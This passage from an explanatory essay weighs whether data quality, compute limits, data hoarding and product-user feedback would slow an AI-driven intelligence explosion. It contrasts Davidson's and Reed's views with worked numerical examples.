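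Data quality is the other problem. Companies have improved their training data by finding better human work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Once AI is better than the best experts, no human can supply higher-quality examples, so AI has to create them itself. Davidson thinks this is possible because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This is a good reply for maths and code but a weaker one for open-ended work, where an AI judge may reward what the model already does well and miss the rest, as happened in the rubric experiments.

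Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because both would make every later stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise go from human-level to somewhat superhuman in 4 months and reach superintelligence 1 month later. If each stage takes 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second stage is still a quarter as long as the first.

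The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If the first stage took 50% longer and the next took six times as long, both would last 6 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Reed's argument is one reason to expect the handicap to grow, since each generation would be further from anything people understand, and mistakes in its tests would become harder to notice. That worry is smaller for improvements that a program can check, such as reaching the same score with less computing power.

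*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, offers a different reason for doubt. In this model, *capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is its research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers, but if AI can't learn the remaining tasks, they eventually hold back the rest of the research. Davidson responds to worries about data quantity by arguing that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. If this model is right, that isn't enough by itself, because AI might still lack the kind of data it needs to learn the remaining tasks.

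*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published a month earlier, is closer to Davidson's view. It finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It also treats data as a possible bottleneck that varies by field. Maths and coding can use synthetic data and fast checks, while biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive real-world feedback. An explosion confined to AI research would mostly avoid that problem.

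Davidson considers computing power a more plausible barrier than data. Some new algorithms work better only when companies also train larger models. If progress would be half as fast with fixed computing power, he would halve his estimate of the parameter that determines whether progress accelerates. An estimate of 1.5, for example, would fall to 0.75, below the value of 1 that acceleration requires. More users would remove this barrier only by bringing in money for chips.

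### The rest of the economy

Reed's case is strongest for jobs outside AI research. Davidson agrees that AI companies will lack data on most of these jobs when the explosion ends, but expects them to collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. If AI could learn from as little experience as humans need, that would be far more than enough for many jobs. A role that only one person performs would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

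How well this would work depends partly on whether the results can be checked. A recording of a bookkeeper has a good check, since the accounts have to balance. A recording of a chief executive shows what that person decided, but the results may take years to appear and depend heavily on luck. Watching more executives helps, but the results don't arrive any sooner. Both sides accept that some real-world experiments will take a long time however capable AI becomes. *Transformer* gives the example of drugs to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

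Davidson's larger worry is that organisations will refuse to share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Reed thinks data holders have far more power than they realise. Davidson uses a hypothetical sandwich industry to show why even a high price from an AI company might not persuade them to sell. Three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third would capture $4 of that because everyone needed its data. An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, which is less than the $4 it could earn by holding out while the other two sold.

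He finds it more promising for the AI company to train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, though AI would learn more slowly than if everyone pooled their data. Distrust, employees' resistance and legal barriers could still cause delays, but firms in a competitive industry would find it hard to hold out after a rival had automated. He therefore limits his guess of a year to competitive industries, which would leave out much of government and other public services.

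### Where product users come in

Reed and Davidson both write about real-world data in general, of which feedback from users of AI products is only a small part. Reed, for example, doubts that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. The people who could find out are the crews who fly the drones, and they may never have used the AI model. An engineer might ask a model for a design, keep every line of it, click the thumbs-up button, and only months later hear that the drone fails in the rain. The signals that Cursor collects would not include this failure unless the engineer reported it.

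If we count only users' feedback, Reed's argument holds up best on tasks and preferences. Users show developers what people want from AI as their work changes, which is Bradley's point about shifting tasks. They also make the kind of choices the Hayekian argument depends on when they keep one product and abandon another. These are strong reasons to expect product quality to depend on users, but much weaker reasons to expect AI research to depend on them, because Reed himself excludes coding and accepts that AI companies can be their own customers there.

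Davidson's position is stronger if the question is only about users. In the explosion he describes, a company's own staff supply the tasks and the judgments. Even his plan for the rest of the economy relies mainly on people whom a company could pay to record their work. He lists companies that deploy AI as one source of information about real tasks, alongside the internet and paid experts.

But the organisations with the data Davidson wants are also potential customers. A hospital that would never let an AI company film its staff might let an AI agent handle its appointments, and the agent's records would show how the work is done. Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and perhaps to keep their best models from those who refuse. Deployment might therefore be the cheapest way to get the data, even if it isn't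 the only way.

The rarer a useful lesson is, the more widely a company would have to deploy its AI to learn it. Suppose an AI agent learns something useful from a situation that comes up in one job out of 200. If 1,000 agents each do one job, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them encounters it. A company could run 1,000 jobs with a few selected customers or hired testers. For a situation that comes up once in 100,000 jobs, the chance is only about 1%, so the company would need either a very large number of users or a good guess about what to simulate.
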